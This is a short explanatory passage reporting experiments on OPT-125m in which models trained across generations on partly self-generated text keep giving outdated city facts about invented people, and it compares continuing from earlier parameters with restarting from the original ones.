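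Le's experiments show that models can keep giving outdated answers after training on newer text. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and moved some of them to new cities between generations of OPT-125m. Each generation trained on a mixture of 30% current text and 70% output from the previous model. When 40% of the people moved each time, models that continued from the previous generation's parameters gave an outdated city for 21% of the people, compared with 8% for models that started again from Meta's original parameters.

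Models that started again were also less accurate when nobody moved. They named the right city for only 19% of the people, compared with 65% for models that kept their parameters. A developer who discards a model's parameters to remove old errors also discards much of what it learned correctly.
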